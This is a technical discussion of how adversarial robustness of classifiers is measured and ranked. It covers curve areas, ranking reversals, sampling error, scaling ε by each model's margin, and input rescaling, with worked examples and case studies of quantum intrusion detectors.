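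| Network | Trained for | Test norm | Accuracy at customary ε | Rank | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C8 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | 62.2% | 14 | 73.9 | 3 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 58.9% | 15 | 60.4 | 7 |
| C19 | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | 70.3% | 5 | 59.5 | 8 |
| C6 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 66.7% | 3 | 87.7 | 1 |
| I3 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞ | 54.1% | 1 | 75.0 | 4 |

C19 is 11.4 points more accurate than C9 at ε = 0.5, but C9 has the larger area under its curve because it is more accurate at larger sizes. Scionis and colleagues plot this crossing and another between two ImageNet networks. They describe the second as the only ℓ∞ crossing they observed above the customary size. Judging from their tables, other ℓ∞ curves also cross. C4 leads C6 by 67.9% to 66.7% at 8/255 but has a smaller area, so its curve must fall below C6's at some other size.

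#### Dependence on the pool and the range

Adding a model to the pool can change every index. If a third model had a distance of 1 on all ten inputs, the frontier's area would rise to 1.06, and the indices of A and B would fall to 0.42 and 0.54. A and B would keep their order, because the same number divides both areas. The frontier reaches zero only once every model's curve has, so the areas include all the measured distances. The index therefore ranks models exactly as their mean boundary distances do. The pool affects the size of the differences between indices, and Scionis and colleagues say that the values are relative to the pool.

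More attack effort can only shorten the measured distances, but it can still raise an index. C9's ℓ0 index rose from 60.8 to 64.6 between 4,000 and 12,000 queries because the frontier's area shrank faster than C9's area. The networks stayed in the same order at all three query limits in six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend much on the number of queries, but it does not test the choice of range.

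That choice still matters even though the index has no reference ε, because stopping the areas below 0.80 would put A ahead of B. A tester also has to choose a limit if the attacks find no error for some inputs, since those inputs have no measured distance to average.

The area gives the step from 0.1 to 0.2 the same weight as the step from 1.0 to 1.1, which is also a choice. If the tester instead gives each doubling of ε the same weight, starting at 0.05, an input at distance d contributes ln(d/0.05). The averages become 2.04 for A and 1.89 for B, so A ranks first over the full range.

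The data can suggest an upper limit on the perturbation size. In a CIFAR-10 sample, Risse and colleagues found that the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two pictures of different classes was 0.27. The point halfway between those pictures is 0.135 from each, so every classifier must fail on at least one of them at that size. For German traffic signs the smallest distance was 0.07, which puts the limit at about 0.035, barely above 8/255. If the area is computed far beyond such a limit, models score higher for keeping their answers on pictures whose correct class may have changed.

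The index also depends on the norm. C6 ranks first in ℓ∞ but 16th in ℓ2, while C8 ranks 16th in ℓ∞ and third in ℓ2. Scionis and colleagues recommend looking at the curves as well as their areas, and choosing a defence according to the perturbation sizes that matter for its use.

### When a reversal is an error

When two classifiers' accuracy curves cross, each ranking is still correct at the perturbation size where it was measured. If A keeps more correct answers than B at ε = 0.25, a different result at 0.75 doesn't change that. The mistake is to conclude that A is also more robust at sizes nobody tested. A leaderboard that states its ε ranks models only at that size, and a reader who uses it to choose a model for larger perturbations is assuming that the order stays the same.

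Other reversals come from the measurement. Huang and colleagues found that the ranking of encoders changed at one fixed ε when the attack ran for more steps, although the networks and their true distances had not changed. Cinà and colleagues note that an attack may work well at one ε and poorly at another. If an attack fails more often on one model than on another at large ε, the measured curves can cross even when the true ones do not.

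Scionis and colleagues propose a shortcut for comparing a new defence with an established one. The tester attacks the new defence with only 4,000 queries. If its curve lies below the established defence's curve at 12,000 queries, the tester can reject the new defence, because more queries can only lower its curve. In ℓ∞, a third of the queries were enough to reject C9 in favour of C6. The conclusion holds for these attacks, but a new attack that worked much better on C6 could still overturn it.

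Sampling error is another cause of apparent reversals. A test set is a sample of the inputs that a model might meet, so its robust accuracy varies from one sample to another. For a true accuracy p and n independent inputs, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.68 and n = 1,000, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. C4 and C19 have robust accuracies of 67.9% and 67.8% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ perturbation size of 8/255, a difference of one image. A different sample could easily reverse their order.

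When two models are tested on the same inputs, the uncertainty in the difference between their accuracies depends on how often they disagree. If exactly one model survives on m of the n inputs, the standard error of the difference is about √m/n when the accuracies are close. C4 survives on 12 more pictures than C6 at 8/255. If the two disagreed on 100 pictures, the standard error would be about 10 pictures, so a lead of 12 would be weak evidence that C4 is better at that size.

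Even two models with identical true curves would produce measured curves that cross, because sampling error would put one ahead at some sizes and the other ahead elsewhere. Comparing many models at ten values of ε makes such crossings more likely. A crossing can be shown to be real only if each model leads by clearly more than the sampling error somewhere on its side of it. PGD-8 and PGD-16 easily meet this condition, with leads of 16 and 10 points, but the point where they cross is less certain. At 8/255 they are 0.38 points apart, which is less than the standard error of about 0.5 points for a single accuracy near 46% on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images.

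## Dividing the perturbation by a model's own margin

A tester can also scale ε to each model. Own-margin normalisation divides the perturbation size by a margin of the model under test and reports robust accuracy at a given ratio r. A model whose boundary lies far from its inputs is then tested with larger perturbations than one whose boundary lies close. The margin can be a distance or a score, and it can be measured for one input or for the whole model. These choices determine what the result means, and one of them makes the test useless for comparing models.

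### Three versions of the ratio

- The per-input ratio is ε divided by the boundary distance of the input under attack, so every input gets its own ε.
- The median-distance ratio is ε divided by D, the model's median boundary distance over the inputs it classifies correctly. All inputs get the same ε, but each model has a different one.
- The score-margin ratio is ε divided by M, the model's median score margin over the same inputs.

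Suppose a model has D = 0.5 and M = 4, and the tester sets the ratio to 0.8. For an input at distance 0.3 from the boundary, the per-input ratio allows perturbations of size up to 0.24, which is too small to reach the boundary. The median-distance ratio allows 0.4, which is large enough. The score-margin ratio allows 3.2, more than ten times the input's distance. The first two ratios are pure numbers because they divide one length in the input space by another. The score-margin ratio divides a length by a difference in scores, so a value of 0.8 has no fixed meaning.

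D excludes misclassified inputs because their distance of zero would pull it down. The exclusion affects some models more than others. For the two models whose curves crossed earlier, it raises A's median distance from 0.475 over all ten inputs to 0.50 over the nine that A classifies correctly, and B's from 0.50 to 0.70.

### Scaling by each input's own distance

For worst-case perturbations, the per-input ratio gives every model the same result apart from its clean accuracy. If a correctly classified input is at distance d from the decision boundary, and perturbations of size up to rd are allowed in the norm that defines d, then by definition some allowed perturbation changes the model's prediction when r > 1, and none does when r < 1.

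- If r is below 1, then rd is smaller than d. No perturbation smaller than d causes an error, so the input survives.
- If r is 1 or more, the allowed perturbations include the smallest harmful one, so the input fails.

An input that the model already misclassifies counts as wrong at every ratio. Therefore

robust accuracy at r = clean accuracy if r < 1, and 0 if r ≥ 1.

The distance d must be finite, which excludes classifiers that always give the same answer. Ngnawé and colleagues define d as the lower limit of the perturbation sizes that can change the prediction or, equivalently, as the upper limit of the sizes that cannot. The result follows directly from the second definition. A model that fails at perturbations of 0.001 and a model that withstands perturbations of 10 have identical curves if their clean accuracies match.

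Scaling the perturbation for each input is useful in training, where the input's distance from the decision boundary can change. Ding and colleagues call the current distance the input's "correct" ε for training, but they compared the trained models using the same values of ε for every model.

In practice, a test at a ratio below 1 can still find errors on some inputs, because the measured distances are only upper bounds. If a search measures an input's distance as 0.5 when the true distance is 0.4, an attack at a ratio of 0.9 may use perturbations of size up to 0.45, so it can succeed. Its success proves that the first search missed a nearer error, but doesn't rank the models.

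The proof also requires the perturbations and the distance to be measured in the same norm. The boundary of the linear classifier with weights (3, 4) was 4 away from the point (3, 4) in ℓ2 but only 2.86 away in ℓ∞. If a tester scales ℓ∞ perturbations by the ℓ2 distance, that classifier fails at a ratio of 2.86/4 = 0.71. The classifier with weights (5, 0), whose boundary was 3.8 away in both norms, does not fail until the ratio reaches 1.

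The per-input ratio also becomes informative when the perturbation cannot point in the worst direction. Fawzi and colleagues searched for the smallest label-changing perturbation within a randomly chosen subspace of dimension m, and divided its size by the input's boundary distance. They averaged this ratio over 1,000 images for each of four networks. When the subspace was the whole input space, the ratio was exactly 1 for every network, as the proof requires. When m was a hundredth of the input dimension d, their theory predicted a ratio of √(d/m) = 10 for nearly flat boundaries, and the measured averages ranged from 10.4 to 11.0. Because the division removes the distance to the boundary, the ratio gives information about the boundary's shape.

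### Scaling by the median distance

The median-distance ratio gives all of a model's inputs the same ε, so it keeps the differences between them. It removes the overall level of the distances. To see this, let model C have twice A's boundary distance on every input:

0, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 1.00, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.40.

C's median margin over its nine correct inputs is 1.00, twice A's 0.50. At a given ratio, the perturbations for C are therefore twice as large as those for A, and the two models fail on the same inputs.

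| Ratio | ε for A | ε for C | Robust accuracy of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 70% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 40% |
| 1.2 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 20% |
| 1.4 | 0.70 | 1.40 | 0% |

The normalised curves of A and C coincide, but C is far more robust than A at the same ε. A does not outperform C at any ε. At ε = 0.50, C classifies 90% of the inputs correctly and A classifies 40%. At ε = 0.75, C gets 70% right and A gets none.

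An input survives a test at ratio r if its distance exceeds rD, where D is the median distance. Multiplying all the distances by any factor s also multiplies D by s, so the same inputs survive and the normalised curve does not change. The curve therefore shows how the distances spread relative to their median, but not how large they are.

The normalised measure also does little to distinguish models at a ratio of 1, and only ratios above or below 1 can separate them. Because D is a median, at least half of a model's correctly classified inputs lie at distance D or less, so every model loses at least half of its correct answers at a ratio of 1. The loss is close to half unless several inputs tie at the median. A and C each keep four of their nine correct answers, and B keeps four of its eight.

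At those ratios the curve shows how evenly a model's robustness is spread. At a ratio of 0.5, A classifies 90% of the inputs correctly and B only 60%, because more of B's inputs are much more fragile than its typical one. At a ratio of 1.5, A gets none right and B gets 20%. The area under the normalised curve equals the mean boundary distance divided by the median over correct inputs, which is 0.45/0.50 = 0.90 for A and 0.57/0.70 = 0.81 for B. So A ranks first by normalised area, although B has the larger mean distance.

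A model can get a worse normalised result because its boundary has moved away from some inputs. Suppose new training doubles A's five largest distances, to 1.00, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30 and 1.40, and leaves the others unchanged. No input is more fragile than before. But the median rises from 0.50 to 1.00, so a test at a ratio of 0.5 now uses ε = 0.50 instead of 0.25. All four inputs with unchanged distances now fail, and accuracy at that ratio falls from 90% to 50%. At a fixed ε of 0.50, the same change raises accuracy from 40% to 50%.

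A tester who publishes D together with the normalised curve loses nothing, because

robust accuracy at ε = normalised accuracy at the ratio ε/D.

For C, ε = 0.50 gives a ratio of 0.5, where the normalised accuracy is 90%. A reader needs D to tell C from A.

### Scaling by the median score margin

The median score margin takes less computation to measure than D, but it depends on the scale of the scores. Suppose a linear classifier has a median boundary distance and a median score margin of 0.5. At a score-margin ratio of 1, the perturbations have size 0.5, and the classifier keeps about half of its correct answers. Multiplying its scores by ten leaves the boundary distances unchanged but raises the perturbation size at that ratio to 5, and the classifier may then keep none.

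Huang and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing the score margin by the predicted drop. The score-margin ratio has no such correction, so it equals the median-distance ratio, up to a constant shared by all models, only if every model's scores fall at the same rate on the way to the boundary.

Trained networks do not meet this condition, as Ngnawé and colleagues found a ninefold range of score-margin thresholds in their experiments. They also warn that long training may weaken the link between score and distance within a model. When training continues well after a network classifies all its training inputs correctly, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point, an effect called neural collapse. Complete collapse would remove the small differences that show how near each input is to the boundary, but Ngnawé and colleagues report that real networks do not collapse completely.

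### Two quantum intrusion detectors

*FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (Ajmal, Halunen and colleagues, 2026) compares two models with very different score margins. Both are small quantum circuits that separate harmless network traffic from malicious attempts to overload a server. The researchers condensed 78 traffic measurements into four numbers between 0 and π. Each number sets the angle by which the circuit rotates one of its four qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. The output is an average measurement between −1 and 1, where positive means harmless and negative means malicious. The boundary is at zero, so the score margin of a correct prediction is the absolute value of the output.

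The models use the same circuit, with 24 adjustable parameters, and the same data. The wide-margin model reached 92.2% accuracy on 500 test samples, and its median score margin over correctly classified malicious samples was 0.54. The narrow-margin model reached 86.8%, with a median margin of 0.07. The gap in accuracy is small compared with the variation between training runs, since five runs of the wide-margin model's training procedure ended near either 92% or 75%.

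Ajmal and colleagues attacked both models with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which is PGD with a single step of size ε. They used 60 malicious samples and counted how often the attack made a detected sample look harmless. They also tried random noise of at most ε in each coordinate and averaged the results over ten draws.

They did not divide ε by the score margin. The ratios in the table are calculated from their published figures and are not a result of the study.

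| Model | ε | Ratio ε/M (arithmetic) | FGSM success | Random noise success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin, M = 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 48.9% | 2.0% |
| Narrow margin | 0.10 | 1.43 | 53.3% | 11.6% |
| Narrow margin | 0.20 | 2.86 | 60.0% | 17.3% |
| Narrow margin | 0.50 | 7.14 | 91.1% | 26.7% |
| Wide margin, M = 0.54 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0% | 0% |
| Wide margin | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0% | 0% |
| Wide margin | 0.20 | 0.37 | 5.0% | 0% |
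| Wide margin | 0.50 | 0.93 | 71.7% | 3.5% |

The wide-margin model is more robust at every ε in the table. At ε = 0.05, which is 1.6% of the input range, FGSM made the narrow-margin model miss almost half of the samples it had detected, but caused no new misses in the wide-margin model. The wide-margin model lost most of its detections only near ε = 0.50. When Ajmal and colleagues ran the wide-margin model on an IBM quantum processor, perturbations computed in simulation still made it miss 28% of 50 samples at ε = 0.30 and 74% at ε = 0.50, compared with 30% and 70% in the simulator.

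Dividing the perturbation by each model's score margin can reverse the robustness ranking and make the narrow-margin model look more robust. That model loses 53.3% of its detections at a ratio of 1.43, while the wide-margin model loses 71.7% at the lower ratio of 0.93.

#### How strong the reversal is

The two percentages come from different sets of samples. The narrow-margin model missed 15 of the 60 malicious samples before any attack, so the attack success rates against it cover only the other 45, while those against the wide-margin model cover all 60. The narrow-margin model failed on 24 of 45 samples and the wide-margin model on 43 of 60, a difference of 18 percentage points, which is about twice its standard error. If the 15 initial misses also count as failures, the narrow-margin model fails on 39 of 60 samples (65%), compared with 72% for the wide-margin model, and that difference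 of four samples is well within sampling error. Random noise gives no clear reversal either. It succeeds against the wide-margin model 3.5% of the time at a ratio of 0.93, which is between its success rates against the narrow-margin model of 2.0% at 0.71 and 11.6% at 1.43.

The FGSM reversal is probably caused by the spread of the distances. The narrow-margin model loses about half of its detections by ε = 0.05 but does not lose 91% until ε = 0.50, so its distances are spread out like model B's, with some inputs many times farther from the boundary than the typical one. The wide-margin model loses almost no detections up to ε = 0.20 and most of them by 0.50, so its distances are more tightly grouped, like model A's.

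If that explanation is right, the reversal should remain when distances replace scores in the denominator. As a rough check, linear interpolation between the tested sizes suggests that FGSM breaks half of the detected samples at about ε = 0.06 for the narrow-margin model and 0.40 for the wide-margin one. If we use these values as estimates of D, the wide-margin model loses 71.7% at a ratio of about 1.2, and the narrow-margin model loses 53.3% at about 1.6. The order is still reversed, so the units of the scores cannot fully explain it. The estimates are crude because a one-step attack can miss nearer errors and the table has no sizes between 0.20 and 0.50.

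#### When noise shrinks the scores

A second experiment in the study shows more directly how the score margin can mislead. Ajmal and colleagues trained versions of the circuit with four strengths of simulated device noise, a random disturbance after every operation. Between no noise and the strongest noise, mean accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 88.2%, but the median score margin fell from 0.54 to 0.06, and FGSM's success at ε = 0.30 rose from 33.3% to 53.3%.

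This kind of noise pulls every output towards zero. Shrinking all the outputs by the same factor lowers the score margins but does not move the boundary. Ajmal and colleagues point out that this shrinkage explains part of the fall in the margin but cannot explain the rise in attack success. They conclude that the samples also moved closer to the boundary. The evidence for the rise in attack success is limited, because the 95% intervals, 23% to 46% and 41% to 65%, overlap.

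Dividing ε by M mixes the two effects. At ε = 0.30, the ratio, calculated as before, rises from 0.56 without noise to 5.0 with the strongest noise. Almost half of the detections still survive at the strongest noise, although a ratio of 5.0 suggests perturbations far beyond the typical distance to the boundary.

#### What caused the difference in exposure

The two models differ in training method as well as margin, so comparing them does not show that the narrow margin caused the failures. Ajmal and colleagues trained the wide-margin model with Adam, which uses gradients, on the whole training set at once, and the narrow-margin model with COBYLA, which uses no gradients, on random batches of 32 samples. They chose this pair to get similar accuracies with different margins.

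The researchers tried to separate the two by varying the length of training with a single method. This gave 18 runs, with six stopping points for each of three starting points, and median score margins from 0.22 to 0.75. None came near 0.07, so the control did not cover the range where the effect had appeared. Within the range covered, margin and attack success had no consistent relationship. The runs that reached high accuracy were also the ones that became vulnerable to attack, which made it hard to separate margin from the progress of training. The researchers conclude that margin is associated with exposure in their data, but that they have not shown that it drives exposure.

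FGSM is also a weak attack, and a longer search could raise the two models' failure rates by different amounts. The evidence comes from one dataset and one small circuit. It supports Ajmal and colleagues' advice to report the score margin alongside accuracy, but it is far too limited to calibrate a correction for margin.

### Whether an equal ε is an equal test

The argument for normalising has three premises:

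1. Models differ in how far their boundaries lie from typical inputs.
2. A perturbation of a given size therefore covers a larger share of that distance in some models than in others.
3. A fair comparison makes the perturbation cover the same share in every model.

If all three hold, ε should grow in proportion to each model's margin.

Paiton and colleagues' distance measurements support the first premise. The second is arithmetic, since ε = 0.50 equals A's median distance but is only half of C's. Ajmal and colleagues argue similarly that results from models with different margins are not directly comparable, even at equal accuracy. They do not advance the third premise, which is the one in dispute.

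The objection to dividing by the margin is that the margin is part of robustness. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines a classifier's robustness to worst-case perturbations as the average distance from data points to its decision boundary, in contrast to the margin of a support vector machine, which is the smallest such distance. Ding and colleagues also treat robustness as distance. On this definition, dividing by the median distance removes most of what the test should measure. C is twice as robust as A by average distance (0.90 against 0.45), but normalisation makes them equal.

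The same ε tests some models more severely than others, which could be given as a reason to normalise, but the difference in severity comes from the models. If the same perturbation breaks A and leaves C unharmed, the models differ in robustness, and scaling the perturbation up for C removes this difference from the result. With perturbations scaled to each model's margin, Ding and colleagues' method would gain nothing from multiplying every boundary distance by the same factor.

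Accuracy at a fixed ε measures how many inputs a perturbation of that size can break, whereas the median-distance ratio measures how evenly a model's robustness is spread over its inputs. A researcher might use the ratio after a change in training to find out whether the boundary moved away from all the inputs in proportion or mainly from those that were already safe. In the example where A's five largest distances doubled, the normalised curve shows that the change was uneven, but it would be wrong to call that change a loss of robustness.

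The third premise is more plausible when part of the margin comes from the units of measurement. If one dataset records brightness from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 255, equal values of ε are not equal tests. Dividing by a shared normaliser, such as the width of each dataset's range, corrects for this without using any model's margin. Risse and colleagues recommend choosing ε with the characteristics of the dataset in mind. A shared normaliser rescales the ε axis by the same factor for every model on a given dataset, so it cannot change the models' order. For example, dividing ε by 2 for both A and C turns 0.50 into 0.25, but the accuracies are still 40% and 90%. Models that rescale their own inputs are harder to judge, because the tester has to decide whether to measure ε before or after the rescaling.

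### Where researchers scale to the model

Some studies choose the perturbation size separately for each model but don't use the results to rank the models. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied attacks that limit the total (ℓ1) change to an image, and asked how much of an attack's success remains when the change to each single value is also capped. At an ℓ1 size of 4 and with no cap, their main attack made an ordinary CIFAR-10 network misclassify 96.0% of the images it had initially classified correctly, compared with only 8.7% for a network trained to resist ℓ1 perturbations.

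With so few successes, the effect of a cap is hard to see, so the researchers also tested the robust network at an ℓ1 size of 12 and a robust ImageNet network at sizes up to 255. They chose these sizes to keep each model's failure rate away from both zero and 100%. They interpret the results at these additional sizes only within each model, and compare models at the common sizes of 4 for CIFAR and 20 for ImageNet.

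Their main measure, retention, is also relative to each model's own result. It is the attack's success under a cap divided by its success without one, and the researchers look for the tightest cap that keeps it at 95% or more. Retention was 96.5% for the ordinary network, at a cap of 16/255, and 96.6% for the robust one, at 32/255. These figures are similar because of the rule for choosing the cap. The caps show how much each attack relied on large changes to single values. The attack broke 11 times as large a share of pictures in the ordinary network as in the robust one, but neither the caps nor the retention figures show this.

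The median score margin is a natural divisor when the disturbance acts on the scores themselves. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, use it to protect models that companies offer online. Someone who collects enough of a model's scores can train a copy on them. The researchers therefore add random Gaussian noise to the scores sent to suspicious accounts, and they want the noise to reduce accuracy by a chosen amount. The same noise can ruin one model's answers and barely affect another's, because the models' scores have different scales. They define the noise level as

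v = σ²/S²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and S is the model's median gap between the two highest scores. A model with S = 2 and σ = 1 has v = 0.25, and so does a model with S = 20 and σ = 10. Both σ and S are in score units, so v is a pure number, and multiplying the scores and the noise by the same factor leaves it unchanged.

If an input's two highest scores differ by S, the noise puts the second above the first with probability Φ(−S/(√2 σ)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This is about 8% at v = 0.25 and about 24% at v = 1, whatever the scale of the model's scores. The provider uses the division to remove differences in margin, because it wants every model to lose the same share of its useful accuracy. Removing those differences would defeat the purpose of a comparison meant to find which model's answers best withstand a given amount of noise.

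The median margin does not account for all the differences between models. If v completely determined the loss of accuracy, one curve would fit every model on the same task. Wang and colleagues fitted a shared curve to all but one of the models on each task and used it to set the noise for the model they had left out. The resulting accuracy missed its target by an average of 3.7% of the target value on CIFAR-10, 8.8% on CIFAR-100 and 8.2% for language models on multiple-choice questions. With a separate curve for each model, the average error was about 1% for image classifiers and 1.4% for language models. When they fitted shared curves to all the models at once, the mean margin worked better than the median on all three tasks.

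They attribute the remaining error to the gaps between the other scores, which the division does not equalise. Noise can change the prediction in more ways if the third and fourth classes score close behind the second than if only one class is close to the top. Noise also affects some inputs to the same model more than others. With noise set to keep 75% of a model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, the predicted class changed for 42.6% of all inputs but for 72.8% of those in the lowest fifth by margin.

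## Models that rescale their input

Many classifiers rescale an input before they compute any scores, which also changes the size of any perturbation already added to it. A value of ε is therefore ambiguous unless it is stated whether ε is measured before or after rescaling, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two models.

### Where ε applies

A tester can measure a perturbation in the raw data, for example as a change in a pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester can also measure it after standardisation, which subtracts a feature's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ, or at the input of the encoder, after any learned scaling. The encoder is the part of the model that turns the data into an internal representation.

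Standardisation turns a raw value x into (x − μ)/σ. The mean cancels in the difference between the original and perturbed values, so a raw change of size ε becomes a change of size ε/σ. *single attack pytorch resnet18*, an example script for the attack library Foolbox, takes pixels between 0 and 1 and divides the three colour channels by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225. A raw change of 4/255, or 0.0157, becomes 0.0685 in the first channel and 0.0700 in the second. If a tester applied ε = 4/255 after standardisation, the first channel could change by only 0.229 × 4/255 in raw terms, which is less than one brightness level. The test would then allow less than a quarter of the change allowed for a model that takes raw pixels.

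The three colour channels have almost the same σ, but σ can differ widely between other features. Suppose a detector reads a voltage with σ = 0.02 and a power flow with σ = 5, each in its own unit. A raw change of 0.1 is 5 standard deviations for the voltage and 0.02 for the power flow. The size of a perturbation after standardisation therefore depends on which feature changes, so an ℓ2 limit of 0.1 on the raw values has no single equivalent on the standardised values.

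In the ℓ∞ norm the tester can convert the limit separately for each channel. *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (Ma, 2026) does this for networks that predict the next day's gold price movement from pictures of past prices, fixing ε in raw pixels and dividing both ε and the attack's step size by each channel's σ. The valid range must also be converted. With μ = 0.485 and σ = 0.229, raw values from 0 to 1 become standardised values from −2.12 to 2.25. An attack that kept standardised values between 0 and 1 could use only raw values from 0.485 to 0.714. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet*, a tutorial for another attack library, avoids the conversion by applying all limits before normalisation.

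If a model doubles an image's height and width by repeating each pixel, one changed pixel becomes four, which doubles the perturbation's ℓ2 size but leaves its ℓ∞ size unchanged. Croce and colleagues apply the same ℓ∞ limit to every ImageNet model, whatever its resolution, and treat preprocessing as a design choice like the network's architecture. They acknowledge that attacks on models with different preprocessing do not search fully comparable sets of perturbations.

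### Mistakes in scale

*Delving into the pixels of adversarial samples* (2021) shows how much an unconverted ε can distort a result. The image classifier InceptionV3 takes pixel values in a range of width 2, while ResNet50 and VGG19 use a range of width 255. With ε = 8, PGD changed pixels by at most 8 for ResNet50 and VGG19. For InceptionV3, the same ε allowed almost any picture, and the largest change was 1.99. The pictures computed on InceptionV3 fooled all three networks every time. With ε = 8/127.5, which is 8 brightness levels on InceptionV3's scale, the perturbations still always fooled InceptionV3 but fooled the other two only 19% and 14% of the time. A reader who saw only "ε = 8" might conclude that perturbations computed on InceptionV3 transfer unusually well.

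Once ε exceeds the width of the input range, increasing it further changes nothing. *Q-MALDetect* (2026), a study of a quantum classifier that detects malware from images of program files, tested values of ε above 1 on inputs between 0 and 1. The success rate of the one-step attack FGSM levelled off at around 85% and then fell slightly. The paper warns against reading the fall as a recovery of robustness, because the valid input range, rather than ε, limits the attack at those sizes.

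Early papers often stated ε in whatever units the model used. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used ε = 0.25 for handwritten digits with values from 0 to 1, and ε = 0.1 for CIFAR-10 after preprocessing that left a standard deviation of about 0.5. For an ImageNet picture it used ε = 0.007, which was the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network's conversion. Because the units differ, the three values cannot be compared directly to tell which test was most severe. *Robust Convolutional Neural Networks under Adversarial Noise* (2015) wrote the perturbation as k/σ, where k is a number of brightness levels, so readers could still see its size in the original image.

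### How a gain changes the area

Fixed standardisation is easy to undo because the tester knows σ. A learned scaling is harder to handle because it differs between the models being compared. Friedewald and colleagues work out how it affects the area under the robustness curve in the simplest case, where a module multiplies every input value by a positive number g, called its gain.

A raw perturbation of size ε leaves the module with size gε. Write δ for this internal size, and let R(δ) be robust accuracy as a function of it. At raw size ε the model's robust accuracy is R(gε). The area over raw sizes from 0 to E, divided by E so that it is an average accuracy, is

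A(g) = (1/E) ∫₀ᴱ R(gε) dε.

Replacing gε by δ changes dε to dδ/g and the upper limit to gE, so

A(g) = (1/(gE)) × (the integral of R(δ) from δ = 0 to δ = gE).

This is the average of R over internal sizes from 0 to gE. Robust accuracy never rises as perturbations grow, so averaging over a longer range cannot give a higher value. If two models have the same R, the one with the larger gain has an equal or smaller area, and a strictly smaller one if R decreases anywhere in its range.

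If the tester stops both models at the same internal size D, the raw sizes run from 0 to D/g. The same substitution then gives the average of R from 0 to D, which does not depend on the gain. Dividing by the median boundary distance similarly removes a factor common to all of a model's distances.

Suppose accuracy at internal size δ is R(δ) = 1 − δ, and the two models have gains of 1 and 2. Over raw sizes from 0 to 0.4, the first model's internal sizes also run from 0 to 0.4, so its accuracy falls linearly from 1 to 0.6 and averages 0.8. The second model's internal sizes run from 0 to 0.8, so its accuracy falls linearly from 1 to 0.2 and averages 0.6. Over internal sizes from 0 to 0.4, both models average 0.8.

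The result assumes that both models share R, but training can make this false. Suppose training halves the weights in the layers after the second module, which cancels the gain of 2. The second model's response is then R(δ) = 1 − δ/2, and it gives the same answer as the first model at every raw input.

| Model | Area, raw sizes 0 to 0.4 | Area, internal sizes 0 to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain 1, R = 1 − δ | 0.8 | 0.8 |
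| Gain 2, R = 1 − δ | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Gain 2, R = 1 − δ/2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Matching internal sizes makes the third model look more robust than the first, although the two are the same classifier. Goodfellow and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained networks on perturbations of fixed size in the hidden layers. If the hidden values had no upper limit, they grew very large during training, so the perturbations became small in comparison.

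### A detector with and without a scaling module

Friedewald and colleagues compared the two ways of fixing the perturbation size on their quantum detector of false power-grid data. Each recording has six time steps of 34 measurements. The attacker can push the estimated state of the grid in two directions, which alters 16 of the 34 measurements at every time step except the first. The detector condenses each time step into four numbers and uses them as rotation angles for four qubits.

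The scaling module multiplies each angle by a learned gain between 0.001 and 1, and the four gains may add up to at most 1.6. Without the module every gain is 1. The circuit encodes each angle twice, so the researchers bound the encoder's sensitivity by

L = 2 × (sum of the four gains).

The bound L is 8 without the module and averaged 3.135 with it. Such bounds are also used in training. *Training robust and generalizable quantum models* (2023) derives one for circuits that learn how to scale their inputs, and *The interplay of robustness and generalization in quantum machine learning* (2025) explains that penalising the learned input weights can make these circuits more robust.

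The researchers trained both versions ten times, with a new random seed each time for the generated data and starting parameters. In their first test, which used clean and attacked recordings together, removing the module lowered the area by 0.049 (p = 0.035 after correction for multiple tests). But the perturbations in this test are themselves false data. Adding one to a clean recording can turn it into an attacked recording that is still labelled "clean", so the test may count a correct alarm as an error.

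They therefore repeated the comparison on the 30 attacked test recordings for each seed, where a second injection leaves the label correct unless it cancels the first.

| Version | Largest physical ε | Area | Detection rate at largest ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| With module | 0.150 | 0.395 | 0.150 |
| Without module, same physical sizes | 0.150 | 0.359 | 0.107 |
| Without module, matched encoder bound | 0.059 | 0.539 | 0.417 |

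At equal physical sizes, removing the module reduced the area by 0.037, with p about 0.10, which is too weak to establish a benefit. For the matched comparison, the researchers multiplied the perturbation sizes for the version without the module by 3.135/8 = 0.392, so that L times ε reached 0.47 in both versions. Removing the module then increased the area by 0.144, with p about 0.002. This p-value is the smallest the test can give with ten seeds, so the version without the module had the larger area for every seed.

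Part of the change was unavoidable, because averaging a falling curve over smaller perturbations raises the average. But the areas would have been equal if the two versions had responded in the same way and the matching had been exact. As in the example of the halved weights, the areas differed little at equal raw sizes, while the larger gain gave a clearly larger area at matched internal sizes. The later parts of the circuit may have adapted to the larger angles.

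The matching could also be responsible, because L is only an upper bound on the displacement that the attack causes. Suppose the learned gains were 0.7, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1, and the attack moved only the first two angles. The module would then shrink the attack to 0.7 of its size, but the bound would give a matching factor of 3.2/8 = 0.4, so the version without the module would face perturbations that were too small. The researchers suggest a bound restricted to the directions the attacker can reach, but did not test one.

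#### Replacing the gains

To separate the gain from everything else that training had changed, Friedewald and colleagues copied the learned gains into the version trained without the module and left its other parameters alone. If the two versions differed only in gain, detection without any added perturbation should have changed little, but it fell from 0.663 to 0.047. The circuit and its final linear layer had been trained on full-sized angles, and with smaller ones the detector missed almost every attack.

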